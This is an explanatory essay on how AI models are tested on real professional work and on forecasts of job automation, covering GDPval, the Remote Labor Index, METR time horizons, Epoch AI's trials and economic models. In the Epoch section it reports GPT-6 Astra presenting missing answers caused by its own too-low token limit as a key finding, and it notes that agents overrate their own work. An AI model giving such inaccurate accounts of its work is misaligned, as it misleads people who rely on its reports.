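OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test models on work from a broad part of the economy. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

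The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a person's without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison. They may sometimes have guessed which was the AI's, since Claude often wrote in the first person and OpenAI's models often used dashes.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round. The experts judged 47.6% of its products to be as good as the human ones or better, which is close to parity but below it. Parity is above 50% because ties count in the AI's favour. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would score 55%. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so part of any score reflects taste.

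Models often lost for mundane reasons. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

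Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that a test of the most expensive models should concentrate on fields where those models are worth their price. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026, although it did badly at software engineering. The choice of fields suits buyers of expensive models, but the test can't measure economic reach, which depends on all paid work.

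### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested models on complete projects in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought past work, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The AI receives the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as completed if most of them think that the AI's version satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it.

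In October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. These were cheaper than average and made up 1.2% of the total value. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of submissions and incomplete work in 36%, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. About 18% had corrupt, empty or unusable files.

Scores have since risen quickly:

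| Date | Best score | Other models in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.1%; GPT-5, 1.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | Claude Opus 4.8, 8.3%; GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 21.3%; GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports the November figures in *The Looming Labor Cliff* and warns that the test covers a restricted sample of projects and that 41.3% is not a share of the world's jobs.

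Part of the rise came from changes in how the agents were run, not from better models. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each agent could at first spend up to $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each model had up to 24 hours and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also criticised each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The Center for AI Safety found this step especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

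The scores depend on human judges, and the evidence that those judges are reliable is weaker than it appears. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed at the time. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Human judges are still much better than automated ones. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed, untextured block. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to notice this, and today's AI agents are weak at using such software.

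### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of task that a model can complete. Its tasks consist mainly of software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method in 2025:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks for pay, with bonuses for speed or success. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
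2. Each model attempts the same tasks without a time limit, and fails only by giving a wrong answer.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results: ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × log₂(H/t). Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. For 80%, the left-hand side is ln(4), or about 1.39, and the horizon is H divided by 2^(1.39/β).

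The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and nearly two hours for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 14.5 hours. Its 80% horizon, however, was only 1 hour and 3 minutes. Together, these two figures give a β of about 0.37, and the curve then implies the following success rates:

| Time a skilled person needs | Claude Opus 4.6's chance of success |
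|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% |

The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% one to an employer who can't check the work cheaply, and such an employer may need an even stricter threshold. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about nine seconds. That figure is too far from most of the data to trust, but it shows that a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours implies little about reliability.

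The gap between the two horizons also shows that task length explains only part of the failures. If every step carried the same independent risk, as in the step-accuracy formula, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is a fourteenth. Some short tasks must therefore be hard for the model and some long ones easy. A reader of *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post, noted that the two horizons used to grow at the same rate. The post estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

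These estimates are uncertain because few tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks from about 80 families. Capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%, and the 80% horizon should perhaps be about 20% higher than published.

The human times matter even more. People, like models, fail more often on long tasks, so *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another LessWrong post, estimates the task length at which models do as well as people. That length can be as large as the figure in the title, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's testers did.

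### A pilot experiment at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI tests models on the work of its own staff. In its first attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and the agents failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) covered five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees.

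In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard. The same month, OpenAI promised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

One task from the October round required models to propose research directions, turn them into experiments and carry out a pilot. They were good at suggesting directions but had more trouble designing workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra's pilot evaluated other language models, with a token budget that limited how much text each could write. Astra set the budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer.

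Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who saw so many missing answers would suspect the set-up, raise the limit and run the pilot again. If a model would have answered 80% of the questions correctly and the limit cut off 22% of its runs at random, its score would drop to about 62%.

To avoid this mistake, Astra needed to check whether its own experiment might have produced the pattern. Better arithmetic or a calculator would not have helped. The mistake also takes a lot of work to catch, because the finding looks plausible in the final report and a reader has to go back to the individual runs to discover that it is false.

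Fable 5.1 failed more visibly on a design task. It received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graph with far too much on it, while a human designer had made a clean, simple one. It could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, though, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed it from the test. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average score down, so the score could stay stable even as models improve. Epoch is also a single small organisation, and another employer might have set a lower standard.

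### Why the scores differ

The tests differ in what they give the model and what they accept:

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A precise request with all the context | An expert finds the product at least as good as a person's |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and input files | A client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
| METR's tasks | A self-contained task, mainly in software | The answer is correct |
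| Epoch's tasks | Real work, with context to gather | The work meets every requirement for an employee |

GDPval gives models context for each task, which is an advantage because finding out what a client or manager wants is often a large part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they removed some of the context, the models did worse. GDPval also leaves out work that relies on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork and contact with clients, so its scores may overstate what an agent could do as a freelancer.

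The kind of product matters too. GDPval calls largely for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance projects require an agent to build a video or 3D model in unfamiliar software. The Remote Labor Index also excluded back-end programming, one of the models' strengths, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. Agents are getting better at operating software, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task.

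Much of the remaining difference comes from counting a project as a success only if it meets every requirement. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in only about 1% of projects. At 95% per requirement, it would complete about 60% of projects, and at 99%, about 90%. Partial scores can therefore rise for years while hardly any finished work is acceptable, and the share of acceptable work can then rise steeply. Real requirements aren't independent, but this may partly explain why the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

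### Use by developers and firms

In all these tests, the model works alone. A trial can measure whether people get more done with its help, and in the best-known one, AI slowed them down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. With AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

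That result came from developers who used early tools and knew their code extremely well. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

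Use inside AI companies has gone much further. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's new code (Linford, *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*, 2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

These figures measure the quantity of code, not its value. If writing code once took 30% of an engineer's time, eliminating that work would raise the engineer's output by 43%, however much code Claude produced. Anthropic's estimate of Claude's broader responsibility is far lower than 90%. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic is also an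 unusually favourable workplace for Claude, because the users are experts and programs can often test the work.

Elsewhere, the effects reported so far are small. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms said they used AI. Their executives estimated that it had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the past three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. Orrell also cites the economist Torsten Slok, who found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest US technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500.

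Executives may misjudge these effects, as METR's developers misjudged their own speed. The current models also did not exist for most of the three years.

### Familiar, long or easy to check

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as often expert but still well behind people in parts of many tasks. He adds that the gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. People who think models can reason generally would expect a different pattern of gaps from people who doubt it.

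Models fail more often on longer tasks in METR's software tests, as they would if errors simply compounded. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. For such varied work, the time a person needs may be the wrong measure of how hard a task is for a model. An image generator can produce in one step a picture that might take an illustrator a day, but current models can't transcribe some tunes that a skilled musician can transcribe quickly.

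Kambhampati's retrieval account predicts that models will do best on familiar work. The early successes on the Remote Labor Index fit this prediction, since they included logos, reports and code for interactive charts, all of which are common on the web. But floor plans and pictures of rings are common too, and Fable 5 failed projects that required them. The web may contain many finished floor plans but few records of someone drawing one step by step in design software, which could explain some of these failures. This is a guess, though, because none of these tests measured how closely a task resembled a model's training data.

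Ease of checking fits more of the results than familiarity does. Epoch found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment. Checking during the work also helped, both when GPT-5 inspected its own PDF files and when a second agent criticised the freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the original failures to agents that could not verify their work, especially when this meant looking at or listening to it. Logos are an exception, because models produced acceptable ones early on even though no program can test whether a logo is good. Code is both familiar and easy to check, so success at coding fits both explanations.

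Sceptics who expected models to remain confined to a few kinds of work would not have predicted the rise from 2.5% in 2025 to 41.3% a year later. Fable 5's rings, animations and floor plans were all better than those of earlier models, though still below a professional standard. Developers may have trained on each kind of work separately, but a general improvement in ability is at least as plausible an explanation.

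GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, but in its pilot experiment it did not work out that its own token limit had caused the missing answers. Anyone who believes that language models can reason generally has to explain this failure. One possible explanation is that the pilot, unlike the games, gave Astra no sign of whether it had succeeded. Epoch could test this by giving Astra the same task with a program that flags unanswered runs. If Astra then corrected the token limit and reached a sound conclusion, the lack of feedback would be the more likely cause of the failure.

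## Forecasts of automation and what they assume about reasoning

To forecast the whole economy from a score such as Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance projects, forecasters have to assume which other tasks models will learn, how much money this will save and how fast firms will change. Their view of reasoning mostly affects the first assumption, and they often leave that view unstated.

### Exposure ratings

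Many forecasts start from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. They labelled a task E1 if a language model alone could do this, E2 if the model would also need added software, and E0 otherwise.

A job's exposure then depends on how much weight E2 tasks get. For example, a job with two E1 tasks, four E2 tasks and four E0 tasks has an exposure of 20% if E2 tasks count for nothing, 40% if they count half and 60% if they count in full. Under the same three weightings, about 3%, 19% and 49% of US workers had at least half of their tasks exposed.

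The ratings are also noisier than they look. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but each rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

Jobs that rely on science and critical thinking had lower exposure in these ratings, while jobs that rely on programming and writing had higher exposure. That was reasonable for the models of early 2023, which wrote fluently but reasoned badly. Anyone who uses the ratings for a ten-year forecast, however, assumes that models will keep reasoning badly. Models have since proved famous conjectures, yet they still do little better than chance at judging research proposals, so a single rating for "critical thinking" no longer makes sense.

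Researchers can avoid the guesswork in forecasts by studying how people actually use AI. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used data on what people do with Claude to compare occupations with high and low AI use, before and after 2023. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the high-use group, with no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

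The details make that conclusion doubtful. The effect was largest for service workers (24.3%) and absent among top earners, but Eloundou and colleagues found higher exposure in better-paid jobs. Low wages had also risen unusually fast in the tight labour market after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be a return to normal. The data end in 2025, before the strongest current models came out.

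### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned exposure into a growth forecast in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper that a journal published in 2025. He estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital:

1. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI. This figure comes from the 2023 ratings.
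2. Firms could profitably automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years, judging by a study of computer vision. The affected share is therefore 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%.
3. Early experiments suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs on a task. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the total saving is 14.4%.
4. The gain in productivity is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over the whole ten years.

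Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%. He argued that the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, whereas in many others the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. The estimate would fall by this much if, for example, 27% of the affected work were hard to learn and AI saved only a quarter as much on that work as on the rest. Acemoglu's argument is close to Kambhampati's point that models improve fastest where a program can check their answers.

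*contra acemoglu on ai*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines why Acemoglu's result, about 0.06% a year, is so far below what many other economists expect. The inputs explain much of the difference. The 23% comes from a technology for which firms often had to build a separate system for each task. If one model could learn most exposed tasks with little extra work, the affected share would be closer to the full 20%. Savings could also grow well beyond those of 2023.

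With larger inputs, simple multiplication stops working. Acemoglu relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small saving raises total productivity in proportion to the affected tasks' share of the economy. Suppose a firm spends $100, half of it on tasks that AI makes 90% cheaper. Multiplication gives a gain of 45%. But the firm's costs fall to $55, so each dollar now buys 1.82 times as much output, a gain of 82%. The gain is larger still if the firm uses more of the cheap tasks in place of expensive ones:

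| Affected share | Cost saving | Simple product | Gain if the mix of tasks stays the same | Gain if each task keeps its share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.67% | 0.72% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 82% | 216% |

The formula is therefore accurate enough for the inputs Acemoglu chose, and his critics should dispute those inputs. It becomes unreliable when AI greatly lowers costs across a large part of the economy. It also leaves out faster research, which could raise growth year after year.

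### Extrapolating time horizons and computing power

Other forecasters extrapolate from a trend in ability. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a 2025 talk from an MIT research centre, extended the trend in METR's time horizons, which were doubling about every seven months. On that trend, a model would have a 50% chance of completing a full day's intellectual work by early 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 14.5 hours in early 2026, about a year earlier than projected.

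A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.1 doublings beyond 14.5 hours. Models would reach that length in spring 2030 at seven months per doubling, or in spring 2028 at the recent pace of 3.6 months. An employer who needs 80% reliability would have to wait until 2032 at the slower pace or 2029 at the faster one.

These dates are for software tasks with checkable answers. Applying them to office work in general assumes that the skill carries over, which is disputed. On the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, the time a person needed to finish a project barely predicted whether a model would succeed.

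Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy in which computing power drives automation. It measures effective compute, the computing used to train and run AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The share of tasks that AI can do is

share = s + (1 − s) × log(C/C₀)/log(T/C₀),

where s is the share already automated, C the current effective compute, C₀ the level at which automation starts to rise and T the level needed for full automation. The distance between C₀ and T, in powers of ten, is called the FLOP gap. Suppose s is 5% and compute has grown to 100 times C₀. If the gap is eight powers of ten, AI can do 5% + 95% × 2/8, or about 29% of tasks. If the gap is four, it can do 52.5%.

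Epoch's GATE model ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty and assumes that more computing power lets AI do harder tasks, whether or not there is data on them. This is close to assuming that AI can reason generally. Epoch acknowledges that leaving out data could make the forecasts too optimistic. The model also leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which could make the forecasts too cautious.

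The economic results depend at least as much on how well tasks can replace one another. GATE describes this with a parameter ρ, and combines the labour on all tasks by averaging each amount raised to the power ρ and then raising the average to the power 1/ρ. If AI supplied unlimited labour for some tasks while people stayed at their old ones, the combined labour input would grow as follows:

| ρ | A third of tasks automated | Half | 90% |
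|---|---|---|---|
| −5, Epoch's lowest value | 1.08 times | 1.15 times | 1.6 times |
| −0.65, the default | 1.9 times | 2.9 times | 35 times |
| −0.2, the highest value | 7.6 times | 32 times | 100,000 times |

If all the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, the default figure for automating half of tasks would double to 5.8 times the original output. At ρ = −5, even unlimited labour for nine tasks in ten raises output little, because the remaining tasks limit it. A user of GATE could therefore assume very capable models and still forecast modest growth.

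In GATE, growth also feeds back into AI, because a richer economy invests more in chips and research, which raises effective compute and automates more tasks.

### Adoption as the limit

The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower process of organisations adapting to them. It compares AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and workflows, which took decades. On this view, a model that reasons very well in 2026 could take until the 2040s or later to transform most workplaces.

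*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to find a new kind of job over the next decade. The estimate ranges from six to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how this affects demand for labour.

Even these forecasts depend partly on reasoning. If every use of AI needs its own data, software and checks, building products will take years. A model that could learn a firm's work from ordinary instructions would shorten that stage, though it wouldn't remove licensing rules or settle who is liable for mistakes. The other forecasts have inputs of the same kind:

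| Forecast | If models generalise well | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratings | Ratings rise for most office tasks, including those that need judgment | Ratings rise mainly where data and checks exist |
| Acemoglu's estimate | The affected share approaches the exposed share, and savings on hard tasks approach those on easy ones | Both stay closer to his values |
| Time horizons | The software trend predicts progress in other fields | Each field has its own trend |
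| GATE | T is lower and the FLOP gap smaller | T is higher, and data limit automation separately |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's view | Firms need less custom development | Each use needs its own product |

### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo

In 2025, according to the Limitless Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040 at 60%. In November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics changed his mind most. Patel says that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

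Patel expects the same in AI research, where experiments can measure progress. He thinks a persistent searcher could make many discoveries there by connecting known ideas, and he gives the transformer as an example. A friend of his believes researchers could have invented it two years earlier.

Patel's forecast therefore depends on AI that is good at AI research fitting as much progress into one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. It doesn't require current models to reason generally. GPT-3 and GPT-6 came out about six years apart, so progress would have to be about six times as fast. In the best evidence he cites, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was only twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

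One objection is that somebody still has to produce the training data. Patel replies with a study he helped fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This answers the objection well for pre-training, but less well for jobs such as video editing, where the useful feedback comes from a particular client.

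Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagreed most about whether AI could improve itself rapidly with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that this or something similar will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo sees a chance of more than 50%. Kokotajlo accepts that current models need far too much data to learn, but expects this weakness to disappear soon after AI takes over AI research.

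Erdil, like Patel, has moved his forecast earlier. He was a guest on a 2025 podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, though the title is only a rough guide to his median estimate at the time. The episode compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well as horsepower.

Experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The same questions had produced dates of 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. The 2023 survey also predates reasoning models.

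### Missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms not hiring, with few layoffs, and names AI as one possible cause.

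It also names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as explanations for the decline. The timing supports these explanations for the early part of the decline, because in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and could complete few office tasks alone. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, nearly half of the gap would disappear.

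Job advertisements are somewhat better evidence that AI plays a part. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A general rise in interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. But technology companies use AI heavily and also hired too many people during the pandemic, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of overhiring.

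Research on graduates has the same problem. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, argues that new data linking degree subjects to employment and earnings strengthen the case that AI is harming graduates' job prospects, but can't rule out the correction in technology hiring as an explanation. Hale (2026), in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, covers a report that found AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. The evidence is consistent with a modest effect on junior hiring or almost none.

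Larger effects may still come. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three scenarios from Anthropic. In one, a fifth of US white-collar jobs disappear in four years. For the 31.9 million jobs in the Burning Glass data, that would mean losing 1.6 million a year, eight times the average rate of decline since April 2023.

### Predictions and outcomes

Some older predictions can now be checked. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic made one prediction about programming and another about jobs.

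| Prediction | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five to ten years, so training should stop | Narayanan knows of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, but their number is growing |
| Kambhampati, 2024: language models can't plan by themselves | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, more than the best classical planner tested |
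| Acemoglu, 2024: AI adds at most 0.66% to productivity in ten years | Executives in one survey estimate about 0.6% in three years |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, but other firms may be far behind |
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years | The entry-level share of postings is down 3 to 8% in industries that use AI widely |

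The executives' estimates are only roughly comparable with Acemoglu's, because they are for labour productivity, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. The executives may also have guessed badly. But if the actual gains are even half as large as they estimated, Acemoglu's ten-year total will turn out too low. Amodei's prediction about jobs could still come true by 2030, but hiring would have to fall much faster than it has so far.

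Sceptics mostly underestimated what models would be able to do, while optimists mostly underestimated how long it would take for employers to need fewer people. Hinton's prediction about radiology was roughly right about the technology but wrong about the profession. However, a handful of well-known predictions is a poor sample, because people remember the striking ones.

More forecasts can be checked in 2027. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research that year. Erdil, despite his median forecast of 2040, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
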